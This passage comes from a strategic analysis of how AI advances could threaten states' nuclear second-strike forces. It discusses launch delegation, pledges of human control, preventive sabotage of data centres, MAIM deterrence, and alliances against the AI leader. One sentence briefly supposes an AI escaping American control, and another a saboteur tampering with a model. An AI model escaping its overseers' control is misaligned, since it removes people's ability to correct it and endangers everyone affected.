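Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to study how people respond to weakness in their own nuclear forces. The game had 580 players in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The organisers told some teams that the neighbour had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off their ability to launch, some that they had such a weapon themselves, some that both sides had one, and some that neither did. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in the disputed region. In the second, which 97 teams played, it invaded and was considering nuclear use.

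No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. The rate was 21 per cent among teams that had the weapon and were safe from attack themselves, and zero among teams that were only vulnerable. These vulnerable teams were also the least likely to put their forces on alert, and many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious. This is an unpleasant finding for a state worried about American AI, because in these games the danger came mainly from the side with the advantage.

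However, many vulnerable teams did plan to delegate or automate launch authority. One gave lower commanders authority to retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on the command system, and intended to tell the neighbour about this. Another would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could fire without further orders if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A third wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders". Schneider and colleagues found these choices in the teams' written plans but do not report how many there were. The games therefore show that intelligent people readily think of delegation under this kind of pressure, but not how often they would choose it.

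The games made delegation look less risky than it is. They lasted about three hours, no opponent responded to the plans, and no player had to face the consequences of a mistaken launch or worry that a general with new powers might overthrow them.

Neither study can show what Moscow or Beijing would do. The survey respondents were British, and 71 per cent of the wargame players were American. Only 16 per cent of the players had nuclear expertise. Putin and Xi have each spent years making sure that nobody else in their country can act independently on such important matters, and a sample of British legislators or American officers can't reproduce that reluctance to delegate. The studies also varied the threat to command or the form of a threat, but not whether the weapons would survive. A government that expected to lose its missiles as well as its communications might be less patient than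 the vulnerable teams were.

### Pledges of human control

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to make similar declarations, The News International reported. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision but not the information behind it.

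Schwartz and Horowitz call the understanding between Washington and Beijing informal and argue that a legally binding agreement with more nuclear states would be a stronger safeguard. Each government has since restated its position separately. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, China said in a November 2025 white paper that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would always keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The white paper covers weapons in general, so the 2024 statement is China's clearer commitment on nuclear use.

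Russia said in its 2026 national report, quoted by the Arms Control Association, that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". In December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

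These promises restrict less than they seem to. They all allow predelegation and standing orders, since a human decides in both cases. They also allow Perimeter, if officers in the bunker make the final choice. Even a fully automatic system might comply, because its owner could argue that the president made the decision when he switched it on. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) criticizes the nuclear states for having no agreed definition of human control and holding no sustained talks on how to apply it. An inspector also couldn't easily tell whether a program waits for an officer's approval. A pledge does make it embarrassing to announce an automated system, and a ruler would have to announce the system for it to deter anyone.

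### The weaker state's choice

Delegation appeals to a weaker state because it is fast and costs almost nothing. A ruler can sign the order in an afternoon, whereas the Soviet Union began work on Perimeter in the 1970s and was still testing it in 1984. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the temptation to be greatest for a state that fears its leaders will be killed or is losing a conventional war. A rival facing a much stronger opponent with advanced AI could be in both situations.

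If an enemy attack and a mistaken launch would do about equal harm, delegating launch authority makes sense only when it lowers the chance of an attack by more than it raises the chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose delegation would halve the chance of attack, and the ten commanders given authority would together have a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake. In a crisis with a 10 per cent chance of attack, delegation would remove 5 percentage points of risk and add one. If the government had panicked and the true chance was 1 per cent, delegation would remove half a point and add one, leaving the country less safe. In an ordinary year the chance of attack is too low to justify delegation, which helps to explain why Soviet leaders kept their system switched off. Delegation kept secret from the enemy would not lower the chance of attack at all.

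Autocrats have another reason not to delegate launch authority, because an officer who can fire nuclear missiles on his own judgement can also threaten to, which would make him formidable in a coup. Podvig reports that Soviet designers aimed to make unauthorised use about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Xi would also have to release his stored warheads to the missile crews before giving them authority to fire would have much effect.

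A ruler who distrusts his generals might prefer automation to predelegation because a machine can't conspire against him. Schwartz and Horowitz think this would make claims of automation more believable from such rulers. But he would still have to trust the people who wrote and maintained the software. He would also be relying on code to protect him from the country best equipped to find flaws in it. American AI might find a way to block the launch order or, worse, to trigger it. A simple circuit or a sealed letter gives hackers much less to exploit than a machine learning system, whose operators might not understand why it had launched.

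A state can protect its nuclear command without delegating or automating launch authority. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin, who was having a hardened command post built, told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system however modern it already was. Blair described deep bunkers under construction in the Urals in the early 1990s, with antennas for sending orders to submerged submarines. Such projects are slow and expensive, but they leave the ruler in charge, and Russia has kept paying for them through several changes of government and doctrine.

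Under severe pressure, a rival would be more likely to give a few trusted officers conditional launch authority, activated only in a crisis, than to delegate permanently or automate launch entirely. Moscow gave officers roughly this kind of authority in the 1980s, when it feared an attack on its leadership. But it expected enough launchers to survive to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that expected almost none to survive would gain little by authorizing officers to fire them, and would have more reason to stop the threat before it was complete.

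## Weighing sabotage and preventive attack

A rival that doubted it could protect its weapons might try to stop the AI leader from developing the ability to find them. That would be a preventive attack, which is meant to keep an enemy from gaining an advantage later. A preemptive attack, such as a nuclear first strike in a crisis, responds to an enemy who seems about to strike.

The mildest option is espionage, which does not slow the leader but may help the rival keep up. The rival could also use cyberattacks to spoil the training of new AI models, or secretly damage data centres and their power supplies. Open missile strikes would be far more dangerous, and nuclear strikes more dangerous still. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state might threaten or attack the people who build or finance AI.

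All of these except espionage work best early. While the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the leader has to be careful how it responds to sabotage. Once the leader can disarm the rival, the leader has much less to fear. The rival would also have less to gain from sabotage, because a finished AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy to many places. Destroying the data centre that trained the model would not get rid of it, so the rival would have to attack the satellites, sensors and missiles that the AI directs.

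The rival can attack in time only if it notices a breakthrough before the leader can exploit it. With the invented figures used earlier, it would have five years to stop a new satellite constellation. But it would notice better software for analyzing existing data two years too late, so to stop that software it would have to attack on suspicion alone.

Even successful sabotage only delays the leader. Suppose the rival noticed a breakthrough at once but needed four years to adapt, while the leader needed one year to exploit it. The rival would have to delay the leader by three years. If each attack set the leader back six months, the rival would need six successful attacks, and the leader would surely improve its defences, and probably retaliate, well before the sixth.

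### The commitment problem

Both states would be better off if, instead of fighting, the leader promised not to use its advantage to threaten the rival's survival and the rival left the leader's data centres alone. But the rival knows that the leader would have to keep its promise even after becoming strong enough to break it with little risk. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when both sides understand each other perfectly. The Hoover Institution traces preventive war back to the Peloponnesian War of 431 BC, which Sparta fought partly because it feared Athens' growing power.

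*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why an American promise about AI would be especially hard to believe. First, the consequences of breaking it may look serious today but trivial once AI has made the United States vastly richer and stronger. A government that needs other countries' cooperation has reason to protect its reputation, but a dominant United States might need much less cooperation. Second, American intentions could change, because a president who meant the promise would leave office within eight years, and overwhelming power might change even that president's mind.

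A rival is unlikely to be sure of any of this, however. Let a be the chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, b the chance that the leader gets it, e the chance that the leader then uses it to threaten the rival's survival, and k the chance that an attack would prevent this. If D is the rival's loss from being dominated and C the expected cost of attacking, attacking looks worthwhile when:

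a × b × e × k × D > C

The figures below are invented. The last column assumes that nuclear war would be exactly as bad for the rival as being dominated, and that attacking has no other downside.

| Rival | a | b | e | k | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Uncertain but partly reassured | 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 2.5% |
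| Convinced | 100% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |

The convinced rival would accept a risk of nuclear war about seven times as high as the uncertain one would. Even partial reassurance can therefore help. Patell and Guest add that reassurance need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up. But the two kinds of rival are hard to tell apart from outside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate.

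### Past attacks on weapons programmes

No state is known to have attacked another's AI programme to prevent it from gaining a decisive lead. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Mueller notes that states have used, or at least considered, nearly all the methods against nuclear programmes that they might use against AI.

| Date | Attack made or considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
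| 1945–49 | Some Americans urged an attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb | No attack; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| 1963–64 | The United States considered attacking China's programme | No attack; China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| 1969 | The Soviet Union hinted at attacking China's nuclear sites | No attack |
| 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq | Iraq lost the reactor but went on to pursue a bomb in secret |
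| 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor in Syria | Syria lost the reactor and did not retaliate |
| About 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges; most experts blame the United States and Israel | Iran replaced them |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites | Heavy damage; Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base |

In every attack that went ahead, the attackers had nuclear weapons and the target did not. China had a few by 1969, and the Soviet Union did not attack, though historians disagree about how seriously it had considered doing so. A rival that attacked American AI would be attacking a stronger country with thousands of nuclear warheads, and the table contains no similar case.

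The Soviet Union after 1945 was in a more similar position because it faced an American nuclear monopoly. It responded with espionage and its own bomb programme, although it had no practical way to destroy American laboratories. Weaker states do sometimes attack stronger ones. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the oil embargo and American shipbuilding would leave them unable to fight later. But Japan did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

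The attacks on Iraq and Iran also show how hard it is to end a determined state's nuclear programme by bombing it. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. A state whose AI programme had been bombed would likewise still have most of its knowledge, and it would have a much stronger reason to hide what was left of the programme.

On 1 March, during the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. These attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can disrupt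 large data centres. They are weak evidence about preventive attacks, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI breakthrough. But they do suggest that a rival might attack American data centres abroad before risking a strike on any in the United States.

### When leaders might decide to attack

RAND's 2025 study of preventive attack examined three scenarios for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the chance of war low in absolute terms in the working-paper version, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

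In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the study's four main variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the other state is inevitable (Clark, 2025). A state about to lose its second strike would expect a very large shift. But it would also doubt that sabotage could stop the AI leader for long, and trying could lead to nuclear war. Much would then depend on whether it thought conflict was inevitable. A Chinese government that expected to fight over Taiwan anyway would have more reason to attack early than one that expected to keep the peace.

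The published version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The AI leader might therefore attack a rival's data centres before the rival attacked the leader's. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which is evidence against the study's conclusion, but only from one case. A rival that feared such an attack would have to protect its AI programme as well as its missiles.

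In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) worry more about attacks by the state that is behind. They start from two assumptions that Americans often use to justify a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. One is that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments understand this. If both are true, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack before the project was finished, gambling that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.

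Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, if American progress stayed secret, or if China thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race. They find all three unsatisfactory. If rivals did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy would be hard because a large project uses a lot of power, equipment and staff. And if China thought it could win, the race would be dangerously close.

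Their argument also means that better security could make an attack more likely. China has less need for sabotage while it can keep up by stealing American models, but if security stops the theft, sabotage may be the only way left to avoid falling behind. Concentrating a project in a few secure sites would also give an attacker fewer targets to hit.

The argument is sound if the two assumptions are true, but Katzke and Futerman don't defend them, so it can't show how likely an attack is. They also cite a wargame of an AI race in which states that were behind regularly went to war. But people playing a game about an AI race are probably more willing than a real government to believe that AI will be decisive.

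### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They expected rivals to disable any such project, starting with covert methods and using force if they had to. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argued that the great powers would already behave roughly this way, and that governments should make the arrangement more stable.

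Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction discouraged attacks because each side could retaliate afterwards, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first. Hendrycks later said the comparison was only loose. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the basic claim that no superpower would stand by while another turned its AI lead into an advantage nobody could overcome.

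Critics have also asked what exactly would trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists such a clear red line among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. AI, however, improves in many small steps, so the leader could keep advancing without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the proposal fails to meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence.

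Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected the main replies in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He points out that Russia doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot down one of its aircraft, yet the uncertainty still restrains it. A rival could also start with small attacks and make its limits clear as it escalated. This is a reasonable answer if AI advances over several years, but a weaker one if the decisive step takes months, because the leader might finish before it understood the warning.

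Fear of escalation is a stronger objection. American leaders might treat an attack on data centres as the start of a larger war, and Delaney notes that China apparently has no way to show the United States that long-range missiles it fires aren't carrying nuclear warheads. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so is not believable. Supporters of MAIM answer that a rival wouldn't have to go that far, since cyberattacks are already common and much less likely to start a war. But such attacks are less likely to stop a determined leader in AI.

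The leader could reduce the damage by spreading its computing over many sites or putting it underground. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win or restrict the race. Delaney reports the objection that computing is still very centralised, and that the time and money needed to move it might let China catch up. A saboteur might also claim to have tampered with an American model, leaving the armed forces afraid to trust it.

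Mueller adds that strong defences may not deter an attack if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. Suppose a cyberattack has a 5 per cent chance of causing a six-month delay, and the rival expects no punishment. Twenty independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of causing at least one such delay. The leader cannot easily threaten to punish a rival that expects to stay hidden, so it would probably face many small attacks even if it had deterred large ones.

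Finally, China may not feel desperate enough to attack. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Mazarr says that, according to most reports on Chinese experts, they expect a gradual competition in which adopting AI widely matters as much as having the best model. The usual reply is that China has less computing power, so it might stay behind even if it stole the Americans' model. That is probably true if success depends on running very many copies, but it could push Chinese leaders towards an attack only if they believed it.

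### Delaney's estimate

Delaney turned the argument for MAIM into three probabilities and multiplied them. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down:

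0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

The result is about 25 per cent, and it changes in proportion to each input. The table changes one at a time.

| Case | China expects disempowerment | China acts | United States backs down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| China half as likely to expect disempowerment | 35% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| China more afraid of escalation | 70% | 20% | 60% | 8% |
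| China readier to act | 70% | 90% | 60% | 38% |
| United States half as likely to back down | 70% | 60% | 30% | 13% |

A lower overall result can come with a higher risk of confrontation. Delaney's figures give a 42 per cent chance that China seriously damages American AI development, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. If the United States were half as likely to back down, the overall result would fall to 13 per cent, but the chance of that confrontation would rise to 29 per cent.

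The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and they are not fully independent. Delaney acknowledges that China would be more likely to act if it expected the United States to back down. He also seems to count the same doubt twice. The second probability already assumes that the attacks cause a long delay, yet he doubts that the United States would back down partly because the attacks might not work. Removing that reason from the third probability would raise the result.

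The estimate also covers more than the chance that a state would attack to save its second strike. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. Economic collapse or an AI that escaped American control could disempower China in this sense even if every Chinese missile remained safe. He treats the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that China would expect disempowerment at all. If the chance that China expected to lose its second strike were only 30 per cent, and the other two figures stayed the same, the result would be about 11 per cent. But China might be readier to act over its nuclear forces than over its economy. Raising the second figure to 80 per cent would make the result about 14 per cent.

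The estimate is also too narrow, because an AI leader might not need superintelligence to find a rival's launchers. Better processing of existing satellite images could threaten China's second strike even if America's AI lead were otherwise modest. China would then have a strong reason to attack that image-processing system, but much less reason to attack American AI in general.

Delaney's six-month threshold excludes a rival's most likely responses, which are theft of AI research and small, deniable cyberattacks. He suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to turn to sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. Open strikes on data centres in the United States are much less likely from either country. The attacker's leaders would have to believe that they were about to lose their second strike, that attacking the data centres would prevent this, and that the United States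 would not respond with the nuclear attack they were trying to avoid.

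## Weighing a coalition against accommodation

A rival that could not hide its weapons and did not dare attack the leader's AI industry could still join some other governments against the leader, which political scientists call balancing, or it could accommodate the leader. A state that can destroy any attacker doesn't need allies to survive, so a secure second strike makes this choice less urgent, and losing it would make the choice urgent again.

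### What theorists expect

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that states tend to balance against the strongest state, either by building up their own forces or by finding allies. Russia and China have relied mainly on their own forces. If those forces stopped protecting them, Waltz's theory would predict closer alliances. Stephen Walt later argued that states balance against threats, which depend on a state's total power, proximity, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. An American ability to destroy Russia's launchers would make the United States more threatening in Walt's sense, even if American intentions stayed the same.

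Walt also accepted that a weak state with no useful allies may side with the state that threatens it. In 1999 William Wohlforth argued that the United States was so far ahead that other great powers could not realistically balance against it. If both are right, a moderate lead in AI would push rivals together, while an overwhelming one would push them towards accommodation. Nobody knows how large a lead would be overwhelming, and the years after the Cold War are a poor guide because Russia kept a large arsenal throughout and could do without allies.

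The rival's choice would also depend on what it had to lose. Goldstein and Salib write that a country with the only effective nuclear arsenal could demand tribute or annex large territories. If rival arsenals survived, superior AI would mainly help the leader win wars in third countries, over which nobody would risk nuclear retaliation. A rival that still expected a few warheads to survive might therefore give way over distant disputes but stay firm about its own territory.

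### What Russia and China have done together

In October 2019 President Putin disclosed that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks. The Russian press reported a software contract worth about $60 million, a small part of the cost of such a system. Neither government has said whether Russia also shares live data from its radars and satellites. The two countries have had an agreement since 2009 to notify each other of missile launches, and they held joint computer exercises in missile defence in 2016 and 2017.

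Russian and Chinese bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019, and flew near Alaska together for the first time in July 2024. In August 2025 Russia reported the first joint submarine patrol, by diesel-electric boats that carry no long-range nuclear missiles. The patrols show solidarity and give the crews practice working together, but they don't make either country's launchers harder to find. Russian fuel for a new Chinese fast reactor may matter more. China describes the reactor as civilian, but it could also produce plutonium for a larger arsenal.

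Russia and China have also coordinated what they say. In their statement of May 2025, they promised to deepen "practical cooperation" on strategic stability and to address threats to it jointly, according to Interfax's *Russia, China to deepen cooperation to strengthen global strategic stability* (2025). China Daily reported their complaint that Golden Dome would support "left-of-launch" weapons, meaning ways to strike missiles and their supporting facilities before the missiles take off, so they were objecting to counterforce as well as missile defence. In May 2026 they called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Xi had hosted Trump in Beijing a week earlier, and The News observed that he wanted stable relations with Trump while siding with Russia on these issues.

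PISM's *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, a Polish study of official Russian and Chinese documents, found that the passages on security had become more specific since 2023. But the partners still avoid promising to defend each other. Legal Daily's *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报（全文）* (2026), the text of the two prime ministers' October communiqué, describes the relationship as non-aligned and not directed at any third country. Putin and Xi had agreed in May to extend their countries' 2001 treaty, which bars each from letting a third country use its territory to harm the other. If either faces a threat of aggression, the treaty obliges them only to consult.

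Russia's 2024 treaty with North Korea goes much further. Each side promises military help if the other is attacked, and North Korean soldiers have fought for Russia against Ukraine. Moscow is evidently willing to sign a defence pact with another nuclear state, so the lack of one with China looks deliberate. Cooperation between Russia and China has so far mostly required little sacrifice from either, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if both thought they were losing their second strikes.

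### What an ally could supply

Warning data would be the easiest help to arrange. An American missile fired from Montana at China would probably pass over Russia, so Russian radars could detect it first. If a Russian radar lay under the missile's path and 2,000 kilometres closer to the launch site than the nearest Chinese one, it would give China nearly five extra minutes. On the earlier estimate, Chinese leaders would have between half a minute and four and a half minutes to decide after their own radars confirmed an attack, so the extra time would at least double that. But they would have to trust Russian data when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Russia might withhold the data to stay out of a war, or exaggerate the threat to draw China into one. A false alarm could also reach both governments at once.

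China would be the obvious supplier of AI, but it is short of chips. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the most advanced American chip China could buy was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China's own chips were probably many years behind. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the United States had just tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent has political reasons to describe China as far behind, but any chip China gave Russia would still leave China with one fewer for its own use.

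Models are easier to share because anyone can copy them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Once Russia had a copy of a model, China could not take it back, so this help would be more dependable than warning data. However, the United States could download the same model and search it for weaknesses. Russian engineers would also have to worry that the Chinese developers had hidden flaws in it.

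Russia could help China's submarines by letting them patrol the Sea of Okhotsk, where it protects its own missile submarines. Chinese missiles could reach the western United States from there, but not from the South China Sea. There is no public evidence that Russia has offered this. The Chinese submarines would have to travel past Japan to get there, and Russia would learn what they sound like. Sharing an area would also make the submarines easier to find. On Stefanick's assumptions, searching for five submarines in five separate areas takes ten attack submarines, but two would have the same chance of finding all five in a single area, though Russia and China could also concentrate their defences there.

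The most valuable help would be a promise to retaliate. Suppose that the United States had a 90 per cent chance of destroying every Russian weapon that could reach it, and separately a 90 per cent chance of doing the same to China. Let r be the chance, in American eyes, that China would retaliate for an attack on Russia. If the United States attacked Russia alone, its chance of suffering some retaliation would be:

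1 − 0.9 × (1 − r)

| Chance that China would retaliate | Risk of retaliation if the United States attacks Russia alone | Risk if it attacks both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% |
| 50% | 55% | 19% |

Once r rose above 10 per cent, attacking both countries would be less risky than attacking Russia alone. A believable promise would therefore make China a target while raising the American risk to only 19 per cent. The benefit would be even smaller if one breakthrough in sensing exposed both forces. In the extreme case, an attack would either disarm both countries or fail against both, and the risk would be 10 per cent, the same as if Russia had no ally. The calculation leaves out the far greater scale of a war against both countries, which might deter an American president more than the added risk of retaliation alone.

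President de Gaulle built a French arsenal partly because he doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris. Putin would have at least as much reason to doubt that Xi would sacrifice Shanghai for Moscow. The leader in AI could also offer one rival a separate settlement. Unless China expected to be next, it might accept and stay out while the United States dealt with Russia.

### Whether the leader's allies would hedge

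There are two good reasons to expect allies to stay with the United States. Nuclear primacy would make American promises more believable, because a president who could disarm Russia could defend Poland without putting American cities at much risk. Allies also mostly trust American intentions, which in Walt's terms makes American power less threatening to them.

Britain and France would still have reason to fear American AI superiority, because their nuclear deterrents depend almost entirely on submarines, and sensors that could find Russian boats might also find theirs. An ally that lost its independent deterrent would be less able to resist demands from a future American president. American pressure on Denmark over Greenland has already given Europeans a reason to consider this. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) advises the United States to consult its allies closely about how AI will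 affect extended deterrence, the promise to protect them with American weapons.

US allies would probably hedge with their own satellites and AI, and by cooperating more closely with each other. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. Polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70 per cent of the public wants a national nuclear weapon. The main motive in both cases is fear that the United States won't protect them, so American primacy might even reduce this kind of hedging. An alliance with Russia or China is very unlikely unless the United States used its advantage against its own friends. Britain could hardly join one anyway, because its submarine missiles come from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

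### Two tests of living with vulnerability

A state can also carry on while accepting that it might not be able to retaliate. China did this for decades. It tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no missile that could reach the continental United States until about 1981, and for the next 20 years it had no more than about 20 of them. In Wu's model, China's ability to retaliate was still far from assured in 2010.

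China confronted both superpowers during those years. Between 1965 and 1969 it sent more than 300,000 troops to help North Vietnam while American aircraft were bombing the country. In March 1969 its soldiers attacked Soviet guards on a disputed stretch of the border. When Moscow hinted at a nuclear attack later that year, Chinese leaders moved out of Beijing and made the small concession of reopening border talks, but they did not surrender the disputed land. They then improved relations with the United States, and from about 1980 they shared stations in western China with American intelligence to monitor Soviet missile tests.

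The Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. Under Western pressure, it withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946 and stopped pressing Turkey for bases. But it also rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and raced to build a bomb. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, though it did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and it lifted the blockade in 1949. The historian David Holloway concluded that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about using force but less cooperative in negotiations, because he did not want to look intimidated. A rival facing a state that leads in AI might be stubborn for the same reason, and the leading state could easily mistake this for confidence.

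The Soviet Union and China did not submit, but neither faced an enemy that could disarm it and win without heavy losses. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 by mid-1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. China had a huge army and territory, and each superpower had to consider how the other would respond to an attack on China. Both countries also expected to become less vulnerable in time. A rival falling further behind in AI every year could not expect that, so these cases are most relevant to a rival that still has a strong army and a realistic chance of catching up.

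### Making concessions

Concessions make most sense when the leader wants something limited. The danger is that it will come back for more. If there is a chance m of another demand after each concession, the expected number of concessions, including the one already made, is:

1 / (1 − m)

With m at 50 per cent, the rival should expect to make two concessions. At 90 per cent it should expect to make ten. If each concession took away 5 per cent of everything the rival valued, it would lose 10 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. A rival might reasonably accept losing 10 per cent to avoid a nuclear war, but would have much more reason to resist if it expected to lose half. As with preventive attack, the difficulty is that the leader can't bind its future governments to stop asking for concessions.

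The rival would rather offer better trade terms, or drop its support for a distant partner, than hand over warheads, even ones it no longer expected to survive a first strike. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler eight years later. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their arsenal. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke. The rival's own generals might also remove a leader who gave up too much.

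### Negotiating limits

The most developed diplomatic proposals come from Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she predicted that sensors and data analysis would expose the second-strike forces of all five official nuclear states within 20 to 25 years. She expected this to happen to all five at about the same time, a condition she called "transparency parity". She argued that equal vulnerability might be stable, though each state would be under pressure to fire its weapons before an attack destroyed them.

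She proposed three kinds of agreement. Governments could declare second-strike forces a sanctuary that nobody may target. They could make their behaviour more predictable to each other by exchanging information, setting up secure links between leaders, or even agreeing on ways to defend their second-strike forces. They could also limit weapons and technologies. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite constellations, missile interceptors and the AI computing used for military research. The last two columns of the table are our own assessment.

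| Proposal | Could the rival check compliance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary for second-strike forces | Hardly, unless certain waters are closed to submarine hunters | The leader could change its targets in minutes |
| Information exchange and secure links | Partly | Information about forces also helps an attacker |
| Cap on radar satellites | Yes, by counting them | Commercial and allied satellites could fill the gap |
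| Cap on interceptors | Yes, at fixed sites; less easily in orbit | Allows better sensors and more accurate missiles |
| Cap on AI computing for military research | Poorly | The same chips do civilian work |

A cap on satellites could make a large difference if states complied with it. Under the earlier assumptions, an attacker that takes a total of seven and a half minutes to hit a mobile launcher after sighting it needs at least three warheads per launcher. If fewer satellites lengthened that delay to 30 minutes, the attacker would need 45. But software that predicted where the launcher was heading could restore some of the attacker's advantage, and counting satellites would not reveal such software. Gottemoeller accepts that limits on hardware will no longer be enough. She adds that the same sensors and data analysis could help governments check that others are keeping an agreement.

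This would be awkward for a rival whose launchers were already too visible. Under the START treaty of 1991, Moscow had to display its mobile launchers in the open on request so that American satellites could count them. A frightened Russian government might refuse to display them again, or insist on inspectors who could count weapons without recording where the weapons would be hidden in a war.

Pimpale objects that the leading state has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the weaker one, and says that traditional arms control has worked only when it placed similar burdens on both sides. The same problem is the main weakness of Gottemoeller's approach, because the common interest she hopes for depends on all states becoming vulnerable together. During the Cold War, Soviet negotiators proposed zones where hunting submarines would be banned, but the United States, which was better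 at it, was not interested.

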